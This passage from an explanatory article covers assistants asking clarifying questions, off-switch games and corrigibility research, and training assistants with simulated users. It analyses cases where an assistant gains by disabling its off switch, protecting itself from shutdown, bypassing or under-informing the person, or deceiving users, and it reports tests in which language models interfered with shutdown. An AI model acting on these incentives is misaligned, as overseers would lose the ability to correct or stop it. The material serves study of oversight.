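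GPT-5-mini asked about 13% of the items, including 6% of the easiest and 17% of the hardest. When forced to choose, it had answered 71% of the items it asked about correctly, compared with 91% of all items. So it tended to ask about harder items, although it would have been right about most of them without asking. Whether it should ask when it has a 71% chance of being right depends on the stakes, which the game didn't specify.

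Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about 24% of the items. When forced to answer those items, it got 78% right, against 77% overall, so on this sample it chose when to ask no better than chance. On the full dataset, the items it asked about were somewhat harder. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, even though it chose the right grid only about half the time.

The wording of the questions was also a problem. One of the researchers judged only 42% of the 72B model's questions relevant to the task. Many were generic questions about which grid the speaker meant. She then answered all 116 questions, giving a clearer description when a question was too vague to answer directly. The model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%. Even when the calculated value of a question is high, asking it doesn't help an assistant that can't use the answer.

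### Choosing a method

| Method | What the designer supplies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to ask when unsure | Cheap and immediate | Questions may not follow uncertainty or cost |
| Confidence threshold | A confidence estimate and a tuned cutoff | Easy to understand | Ignores what is at stake |
| Fine-tuning | Simulated users, a reward and a training run | Can teach the model which questions are useful | Learns only what the reward and practice cover |
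| Calculation while running | Estimates of results and costs | Adapts to new costs without training | Uses more computing and relies on the model's own estimates |

Prompting is a reasonable start when mistakes do little harm and users can correct them. The reference games and the Gemini results suggest that developers should test whether it works, because the instruction alone guarantees little.

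Fine-tuning makes sense for a product that does one kind of task many times, but it may not carry over to other tasks. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning method from kitchen tasks to factual questions, the resulting model scored 0.45, while the same base model scored 0.49 by answering immediately. They suspect that the training rewarded questions that made a short reference answer more predictable without necessarily improving the final answer.

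Calculating the value of each question makes the most sense when stakes vary a lot between requests or when users value their time differently. It could also be combined with fine-tuning. A model trained like the MIT team's could write the questions, and a calculation like REVOIR's could be used to decide whether to send them. This would supply the stopping rule that the MIT team's training lacked, but none of these studies tested the combination.

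### Signs of asking too much or too little

A tester learns very little from how often an assistant asks questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked both too much and too little in the same test. It asked questions about 26% of the easiest grids, most of which it would have got right without asking, but it was right on only 63% of the hardest grids that it didn't ask about. A tester therefore needs requests whose real meaning is known, and has to check what would have happened if the assistant had made the other choice.

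These are signs that an assistant asks too much:

- Its final result is the same whichever answer the user gives. The tester can check this by replaying the conversation with each plausible answer.
- It asks about clear requests as often as about ambiguous ones.
- When the tester forces it to act without asking, it does as well on the requests it wanted to ask about as on the others.
- It asks just as often when the user can easily undo a mistake, or when its instructions put a higher price on questions.
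- Its questions are generic, or they ask for something the user has already said.

And these are signs that it asks too little:

- Making it ask one more question improves the result by more than the question costs.
- It gives materially different results when the tester repeats the same request, but doesn't ask in any of the runs.
- Users' corrections often supply a fact that one short question would have revealed.
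- It doesn't ask more often when a mistake would be expensive or permanent.
- Its answers get longer and longer because they try to cover every possible meaning.

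## Letting the person stop or correct the machine

An assistant that asks good questions will still sometimes misunderstand the answer, or fail to ask when it should. The person then needs a way to stop it. An off switch works only if the assistant leaves it alone. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an assistant with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to keep the person from using the switch.

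Researchers call an assistant corrigible if it lets people correct it. The usual definition, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, has four parts. The assistant must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

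### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could give a machine a reason to leave its switch alone. Their game is an assistance game with a single decision. The assistant has an action in mind that is worth u to the person. She knows u, and the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can do one of three things:

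- **Act** without consulting her, which is worth u.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth u, or switches the assistant off, which is worth 0.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Waiting therefore gives the larger of u and 0, so its expected value is E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than E[u], the expected value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. It is greater than both whenever the assistant assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative.

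Suppose an assistant has drafted an email to one of the person's clients. Sending it is worth 10 with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it offends the client and is worth −20.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Send the email | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than sending, which is the expected harm the person prevents (0.2 × 20). This is again the value of information, since the machine learns from her decision at the switch as it would from her answer to a question.

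The assistant's incentive to keep the switch depends on why she presses it. If a power cut stopped the assistant half the time, regardless of what the email said, waiting would be worth half of 4. The assistant would do better by protecting itself from power cuts, because they carry no information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress this difference between a person's decision and a random event. An assistant that treated the person as one more random event would have no reason to keep the switch.

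### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She lets a good email through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4, the value of sending the email without asking, when e is 1/3. If she errs more often than that, the assistant does better by ignoring her.

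The limit on e shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Probability that the email is good | Value of sending | Value of waiting, person never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An assistant that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and does worse by waiting if she ever makes a mistake. Sometimes the assistant is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it's supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

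A constant error rate is a crude model of a person. With the Boltzmann model and β = 0.1, the person wrongly stops a good email 27% of the time but lets a bad one through only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.4. At β = 0.05 it is worth 3.9, which is slightly too low to give the machine an incentive to wait.

For a bell-shaped belief about u with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

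advantage of waiting = σ² × (average increase in her chance of approving per unit of u) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the assistant's best guess)

The first term is what the assistant gains because her decisions track u. It disappears when the assistant is certain, since σ² is then 0. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she overrode it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later replaced the bell-shaped belief with any belief, allowed any pattern of human error, and found that the assistant's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

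Making the assistant too unsure of itself can make it less useful. Suppose 99% of its emails are good and the person errs 10% of the time. Sending is then worth 9.7 and waiting 8.89. An assistant programmed to believe that only 80% are good will always wait, so the person loses 0.81 per email. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

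### When stopping has a price

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined three assumptions behind the result: that the person is rational, that giving feedback is no burden to her, and that the game lasts one round. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) The burden of giving feedback has the same effect as the burden of answering questions. If reading a draft lowers the person's payoff by 4, the machine no longer has an incentive to show it to her.

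The original game's limit to a single round matters more, because it leaves out what is lost after the assistant is switched off. An assistant that is off can't do anything useful later or learn more about what the person wants.

Suppose the assistant expects to do further work worth F if it stays on after the email, and the person thinks only about the email when she decides. Sending without asking is now worth 4 + F. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (10 + F), or 8 + 0.8F, because there is a 20% chance that she will switch the assistant off. If F is above 20, the assistant does better by sending without asking. If she took the later work into account, waiting would again be at least as good as sending. A designer can also avoid the conflict by letting her reject one email without switching the assistant off, which makes waiting worth 8 + F. People should therefore be able to make small corrections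 without switching a machine off.

### When the assistant's assumptions are wrong

The proof also assumes that the assistant's belief about u is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in the reward function can remove the assistant's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

In his example, the hidden goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 under the first goal and −50 under the second. The person recommends an action, and the assistant decides whether to follow the recommendation. One assistant in ten has a plus sign where the minus sign should be, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 under the first goal and 54 under the second. Both values are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends, and learning more about θ doesn't help. In 5% of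 all cases, the assistant is faulty and the person has the second goal. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey. The assistant is supposed to infer from the instruction that carrying on would be bad, but carrying on isn't bad under any of the goals the faulty assistant considers possible. Lazarski and Fisac's block-building robot, which nobody could steer away from the wrong shape, had a milder form of the same problem.

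Carey then programs the assistant to shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the assistant disobeys. A working assistant gives the person a value of 1 and a faulty one gives 0, for an average of 0.9. But this fails again if the assistant can avoid situations where the shutdown button works, because the faulty one still calculates a gain from carrying on.

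Two obvious changes to the reward don't fix this. If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, even assistants that work properly shut down, so nobody benefits from them. If shutting down earns exactly what the assistant would have expected from continuing, small incentives determine its behaviour. It leaves the button alone if disabling it would bring a slight loss, but disables it for a slight gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

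Milli and colleagues had proposed a different safeguard earlier in 2017. The assistant obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model of the person predicts their orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys permanently. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. The person keeps ordering the better action, the assistant predicts every order correctly, and after the trial it performs the worse action forever.

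A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post replies to Carey that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is a fair defence of assistance games in general, but it is less convincing about off switches, because people need them most when something else has gone wrong. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the reward function and the beliefs are wrong. The assistant should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game, but he lists requirements and leaves the design to others.

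### After the assistant has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the assistant's only evidence about u is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source of evidence might disable the switch, learn about u from that source, and then decide alone.

For example, suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so showing her the email is worth 6.8. The assistant could instead disable the switch and study her past correspondence, which lowers the value by 0.5. It expects the correspondence to reveal whether the email is good, so it expects to send only good emails, for a value of 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. If it reads the correspondence correctly, she is better off. If its model of her is wrong and it judges every email to be good based on the correspondence, it sends them all, and the true value is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

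The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant has a reason to defer only while the person knows something useful that it doesn't. A capable enough assistant can find that out by other means, and from then on it acts on whatever it believes. It can also predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown before it has finished learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it that it should let them switch it off, since only they know the colour. The machine asks them what the colour is, and once it knows, it has no more reason to defer to them.

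The same article reports that Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this could happen. Russell objected that the paperclip machine must have started with a belief that gave zero probability to everything people really want. With a broad starting belief, he said, the assistant would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also pointed out that the assistant can propose "keep observing" as an action. Nobody needs to stop it if observing is harmless, but the person might object if it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, so in that case the assistant should wait for her approval. In his view, even a starting belief that leaves out the true goal may be good enough if it includes a goal that gives people 99.9% of what they want.

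Yudkowsky replied that an assistant stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on an average of the goals it hasn't ruled out. He expects that average to be disastrously far from what people want under any learning rule that anyone knows how to write. If somebody found a rule that worked, he says, the assistant would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off.

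According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell's remedy of broad starting beliefs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The assistant in the donut shop example had the right goal among the possibilities it considered and still became almost certain of the wrong one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that more observation alone can't prevent such errors. So uncertainty keeps the off switch working as long as the assistant has important things to learn from people, but people can't rely on that uncertainty to protect them from an assistant that has learned the wrong thing.

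### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

Everything so far has assumed that the person knows whether the action is good. But the assistant may have read code or a contract that she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant may then do best by not consulting her, even if she is perfectly rational and they share the same reward.

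In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant has that information. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Person's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
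| 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't infer from its request which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall expected value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

In the best pair of policies, which is worth 1.75, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can then infer that any request is about new code, and she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The assistant bypasses her half the time, partly because asking only about new code makes its requests more informative.

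Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person sees only the first digit, the best result is worth 1 and comes from the assistant always asking. If she sees the whole version number, the best result rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her a limited number of messages can also make it ask less. Better information never lowers the best joint result, but it can make the assistant defer either more or less.

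A cleaner remedy is to let the assistant tell the person everything it has observed. If it can do this, there is always a best pair of policies in which it defers every time. In the file example, the person would then allow the code only in the two cases where it works, and the expected value would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, which is higher than the assistant could achieve by acting on its own. However, few people can take in everything an assistant has seen during hours of work.

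The case for disclosure also assumes that the person uses what she learns well. Garber and colleagues consider a person who ignores what the assistant's request implies about the information it has. Giving her better observations can make the result worse, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses the person only when this gives her a better result is still a concern, because the shared reward may not capture everything she cares about. Their examples are small and last one round, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in real life.

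### Obedience as a rule

Designers can instead make the assistant stop when told to, whatever it believes. This table compares the two approaches for the client email. The true chance that the email is good is still 80%, and the assistant that defers by rule always shows the person the draft.

| Situation | Defers only when uncertain | Defers by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, person errs 10% of the time | 6.8 | 6.8 |
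| Wrongly certain that the email is good, person errs 10% of the time | 4 | 6.8 |
| Correct belief, person errs half the time | 4 | 2 |

A rule that the assistant must always obey an instruction to stop protects people when the assistant has bad beliefs. Relying on the assistant's uncertainty about what people want instead protects them when the person giving the instruction has bad judgement. For an adult supervising a system that nobody fully understands, bad beliefs seem the greater danger. A designer can combine the two approaches by having the assistant use the value of information to decide when to ask, but obey every instruction to stop. The rule interferes little with the assistant's work because it applies only when somebody gives the instruction. The designer must specify who is allowed to give it, so that a toddler in a self-driving car, for example, can't stop the car.

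Carey's examples show why a rule to obey the button isn't enough, since the assistant may still gain by keeping people away from the button. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with this by giving the assistant five separate goals: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The goals are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi claims to prove that this works in the partially observable off-switch game and to give guarantees for tasks with many steps. The file example gives a good reason to combine obedience with honesty. An assistant that always deferred but kept quiet about the code would achieve 1 instead of 1.75, but it would achieve 2 if it truthfully said which code it had.

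Companies that build language models mostly rely on rules too. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids the models to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own judgement and uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer.

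They also have a practical reason for this choice. A language model doesn't normally keep an explicit belief about its user's goals, so the proof for the off-switch game doesn't apply to it directly. Yudkowsky argued in the 2022 exchange that nobody knew how to give a system trained by deep learning such a belief. Russell agreed that this was a problem for deep learning but thought future systems might combine deep learning with methods that designers can program more directly. REVOIR computes probabilities, but only to choose questions.

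A rule that a model learns in training is also much weaker than Carey's verified module. The model has learned to follow the rule in situations like those in its training, but nobody can prove that it will do so elsewhere. In tests, some current language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes even when instructed to allow it. Developers therefore also need ways to stop a model that don't depend on its cooperation, such as withdrawing its passwords or using a system it can't change to cut off its computing power.

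## Training an assistant with simulated people

Designers can write down a rule about stopping, but an assistant has to learn most helpful behaviour through practice. Reinforcement learning often takes millions of attempts, far too many for people to take part in. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, the training took about 8.2 million steps. A person making one move a second would need about 2,300 hours to take part in all of them, and the assistant would be useless to her for much of that time.

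Recorded conversations can only partly replace live people in training. A recording contains a person's reply to one particular message, so if the assistant tries a different message, nobody knows what that person would have answered. RLHF mostly avoids this problem because its raters judge finished outputs. An assistance game needs a partner who reacts to whatever the assistant does, so researchers train with a simulated user, a program that stands in for the person.

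### Two programs collecting fruit

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained an assistant and its simulated user together. The two players move around a five-by-five grid that contains ten lemons and plums. Only the simulated user knows which fruit to collect. Both players gain a point for each correct piece and lose one for each wrong piece. A game lasts ten moves.

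Both players learned from the shared score over about four million games. The assistant's network doesn't change during a game, but it has a memory, so during training it learned to work out the goal from its partner's first few moves. In a simpler version of the task, an assistant without a memory never collected any objects.

The players also developed habits that nobody had programmed. In one version each player could see only the neighbouring squares, and the assistant knew the goal in only half of the games. When the assistant didn't know whether to take an object, it moved into its partner's view. The partner then stepped closer if the assistant should take the object.

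Ten people then took the partner's place in the fruit game. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the two programs had averaged 4.6 together. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, people and the assistant averaged 4.7, which is not statistically different from the two programs' score. Woodward and colleagues concluded that the assistant coordinated well with people but sometimes misread them, because it had adapted to one partner's signals. They had used no human data in training, so nothing had made those signals more like human ones.

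### A game with 10^400 possible houses

In the Minecraft game, only the person can see the blueprint of a house. The person and the assistant both move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks. There are ten block types, counting air, and about 10^400 possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so an assistant could keep a probability for each, but Minecraft has too many possible houses for that.

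The shared reward is the number of block changes the house needed before the step, minus the number it needs afterwards. A correct change earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Suppose the house needs 120 more changes. If the person places a correct block while the assistant places a wrong one, the house still needs 120, so both players receive 0. The assistant can't tell from that 0 alone that its own block was wrong.

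Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. A program trained with PPO easily built houses when it could see the blueprint, but ended up building almost nothing when it couldn't. Early in training, most guesses are wrong. If a block has a 20% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while standing still earns 0. The assistant therefore learned to stand still before it had learned enough about houses to guess well. Once it stopped placing blocks, it also got little evidence about which ones would have been right.

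The researchers tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type. The assistant's share of the finished house rose from about 2% to 7%. But they warn that giving up the shared reward could be dangerous, because an assistant that earns points only for its own blocks may gain by keeping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

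### How AssistanceZero works

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and that picks moves by simulating what might follow. Simulating ahead requires knowing what each action will earn and what the other player will do next, and the Minecraft assistant knows neither. It therefore uses a neural network that takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

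- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks
- how much reward to expect from here on
- for each position in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

A tree search then uses these outputs to look ahead. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws a likely human action from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting state. To estimate the reward, it averages over the predicted block types. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, and then uses the network's estimate of future reward. After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

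If the network gives an 80% probability that a wall has stone at a certain position, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Suppose the assistant builds a whole row at that height and the person then breaks one of its blocks. If the network now gives each remaining block in the row a 10% chance of belonging to the house, breaking one is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so the assistant removes them too. The trained assistant removed blocks in this way when it worked with real people. Because the search adds each imagined human action to the history and updates the predictions, it can also take into account what the assistant would learn later. The search doesn't have to list whole houses because the reward is a sum over individual blocks.

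Each output has its own training target. Training moves the predicted actions towards the search's choices and the value estimate towards the reward that followed. It compares the goal prediction with the real house, which the training program has access to but the assistant doesn't. This comparison gives the network a much clearer signal than the reward does, because the correct answer is available for every position, whether or not the assistant placed a block there.

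In tests on new houses, with a human model that imitated recorded players, the assistant built 27% of the house. The pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the human model built alone, and the human model took 158 place and break actions instead of 200. Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so the advantage over PPO came from training and not from extra computation during play. In a separate, smaller test, an assistant without memory contributed nothing.

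### Choosing a human model

These results depend on the program that plays the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such programs of three kinds. Reward-based models learn to build the house as efficiently as they can. Imitation models learn to predict what recorded people did. Combined models start from an imitation model's predictions and use a search to favour actions that also earn reward. The recordings came from only five people, who played 18 games between them. In half of the games, an experienced player acted as the assistant.

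The table shows both reward-based models and, for the other two kinds, the versions trained on all 18 games. Prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actions a person took when building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
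| Reward-based, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people badly. The imitation model predicts best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors add up. One odd move puts it in a situation that no recorded player was in, where its next prediction is worse. The combined model predicts almost as well as the imitation model and builds at nearly the same speed as people.

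The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with combined models did best overall, and those trained with reward-based models did worst. Similarly, in Overcooked, agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did badly with human-like partners. A designer with a few recordings should therefore start from imitation, check whether the model does the task as well as people do, and add some reward-seeking if it doesn't. In Minecraft, the team had to tune how much to add, because with less weight on imitation the combined model built 60% of the house in five minutes, much faster than people.

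With the combined model as its partner, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human model's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. It was trained first on 10,000 games generated by the imitation model and then on recordings of one expert in only nine games, so the comparison doesn't show what imitation could achieve with many good examples.

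### The Minecraft trial with people

In the trial, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human player. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
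| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert person | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The margins are 90% confidence intervals. People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. They found the imitation-trained assistant no help at all.

The trial is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people with goals it has never seen. It doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the researchers had no full RLHF baseline. They argue that RLHF fits the game poorly because a rater would have to compare single actions, most of which are movements, and could hardly say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Raters might have been able to compare longer stretches of play, like the clips in the 2017 experiment. The participants' goals were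 also unusually clear, since each could look at a blueprint. Someone still deciding what her house should look like would be harder to simulate and to help.

### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same approach could train a language model. Each message is an action, and the hidden goals come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model plays a person with one of these tasks, and another judges the result. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated person. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that person wouldn't notice.

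*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes training close to this sketch. The user's intent is hidden only from the assistant, and a conversation lasts up to five rounds. The main difference from AssistanceZero is that the assistant learns from a single score for the whole conversation, without separately predicting the goal. In Minecraft, learning from reward alone failed. A language model probably needs the separate prediction less, because it has already learned from human text what people tend to mean, while the Minecraft network had to learn from scratch what a house looks like.

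Other researchers have trained language models with simulated users on many kinds of task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, describes a progression from cooperative simulated users to vague and emotional ones. One framework it covers, UserRL, includes travel planning, persuasion and clarifying unclear requests.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

Ordinary RLHF scores a reply by itself, and a question usually looks worse than an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed this by scoring each reply according to the conversations that might follow. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, continues the conversation with the assistant several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the results. The score for a conversation is

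success at the task − min(λ × length, 1) + a judge's rating of the interaction

Here λ sets how heavily length counts, and the penalty can't exceed 1. The judge is another language model, whose rating runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a user asks for code but leaves out an important detail. The training program simulates four conversations that follow a clarifying question, and all of them end with correct code. If correct code scores 1 and the extra message lowers the score by 0.1, the question scores 0.9. The program also simulates four conversations that follow an immediate guess. The guess is right in one, which scores 1. The user has to correct it in two, which score 0.8 each, and accepts wrong code in the last, which scores 0. The guess averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.65, so training favours the question. If the program had scored only the first reply for correct code, the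 guess would have averaged 0.25 and the question 0.

This rewards questions for the information they bring, much as REVOIR does, but the simulation happens during training, not during real conversations. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computing, so Wu and colleagues looked only a few rounds ahead. In their document task, looking two rounds ahead gave a good balance between results and the computing required.

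The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The table shows results for the version trained during conversations with the simulated user, using pairs of replies ranked by the new reward.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | Overlap with the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code | Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
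| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline, with absolute gains of about two to four points. A judge's score for interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the document task, but this gain is less convincing because the training reward includes a very similar measure.

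After training on code, the model also asked for clarification more often on reading questions it hadn't practised, but it wasn't very selective. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

In a trial, 201 people wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight rounds. Those with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the untrained one. They also took 15.6% less time than those whose assistant had only been prompted to ask questions. One participant said the trained assistant made her think of things she had never considered, while another complained that it asked for information she had already given. On this evidence, rewarding later results helps real users, but it hasn't eliminated needless questions.

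### Models trained to imitate users

GPT-4o-mini was trained as a helpful assistant, so it is an odd choice for simulating a user. Such models tend to write clear, complete requests and to go along with whatever the assistant suggests. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models specifically to simulate users. They had GPT-4o summarise, in general terms, what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. They then trained a model to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would end the conversation.

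The summary lets the researcher choose the task, but it has to leave some details for the model to fill in. Otherwise, the simulated user simply repeats the summary.

Researchers usually measure such a model by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each point. On conversations from a separate collection, the larger user model had a perplexity of 7.4, while the best assistant model playing a user had 20.8. Starting from a model that had never been trained as an assistant worked better than starting from one that had. When Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o on coding and maths, its success rate was 57.4% with the user model playing the user and 74.6% with a prompted assistant model in that role.

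A more realistic simulated user is useful only if it produces a better assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested whether it does by training the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and changing nothing else. In a trial, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing, comparing two assistants' replies side by side and choosing the better one at every turn.

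| Comparison | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with an imitation user, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with an imitation user, against trained with a role-playing user | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing user had no detectable effect on people's choices. Giving the role-playing user varied personalities helped in automated tests but didn't close the gap. Replacing it with a much stronger language model didn't close the gap either, but enlarging the imitation user did produce a better assistant. The improvement was greatest in creative writing, with no clear difference in maths or coding.

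This result seems to conflict with the CollabLLM trial, in which training with a role-playing user helped. The two projects used different assistants, rewards and training methods, so neither settles whether role-playing users are good enough. But the controlled comparison is a good reason to train a user model on real conversations when a designer has them.

Newer work goes beyond imitation, as the combined models did in Minecraft. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user on human conversations, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it when to show 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. In eight environments, agents trained with this simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, when tested with each of nine user models that were new to them. The method can also turn the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching for the agent, which can't see those thoughts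 after training. AssistanceZero uses the hidden blueprint in a similar way.

Training with less helpful simulated users doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removed information from what simulated users said throughout training, in some conversations, or on a schedule. None of these methods produced an assistant that served weak users better than one trained with strong users. A likely explanation is that good and bad questions earn the same reward if the user never reveals a fact that the reward depends on.

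Designers must also decide who scores the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates each reply from its own point of view. Assistants trained on these ratings met more of the requirements on a set of real tasks than assistants trained with a separate judge, and needed less computing. However, using the simulated user's ratings brings back the incentive to deceive the user. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to remove that incentive by having a separate judge look at the task itself.

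### Helping without inferring the goal

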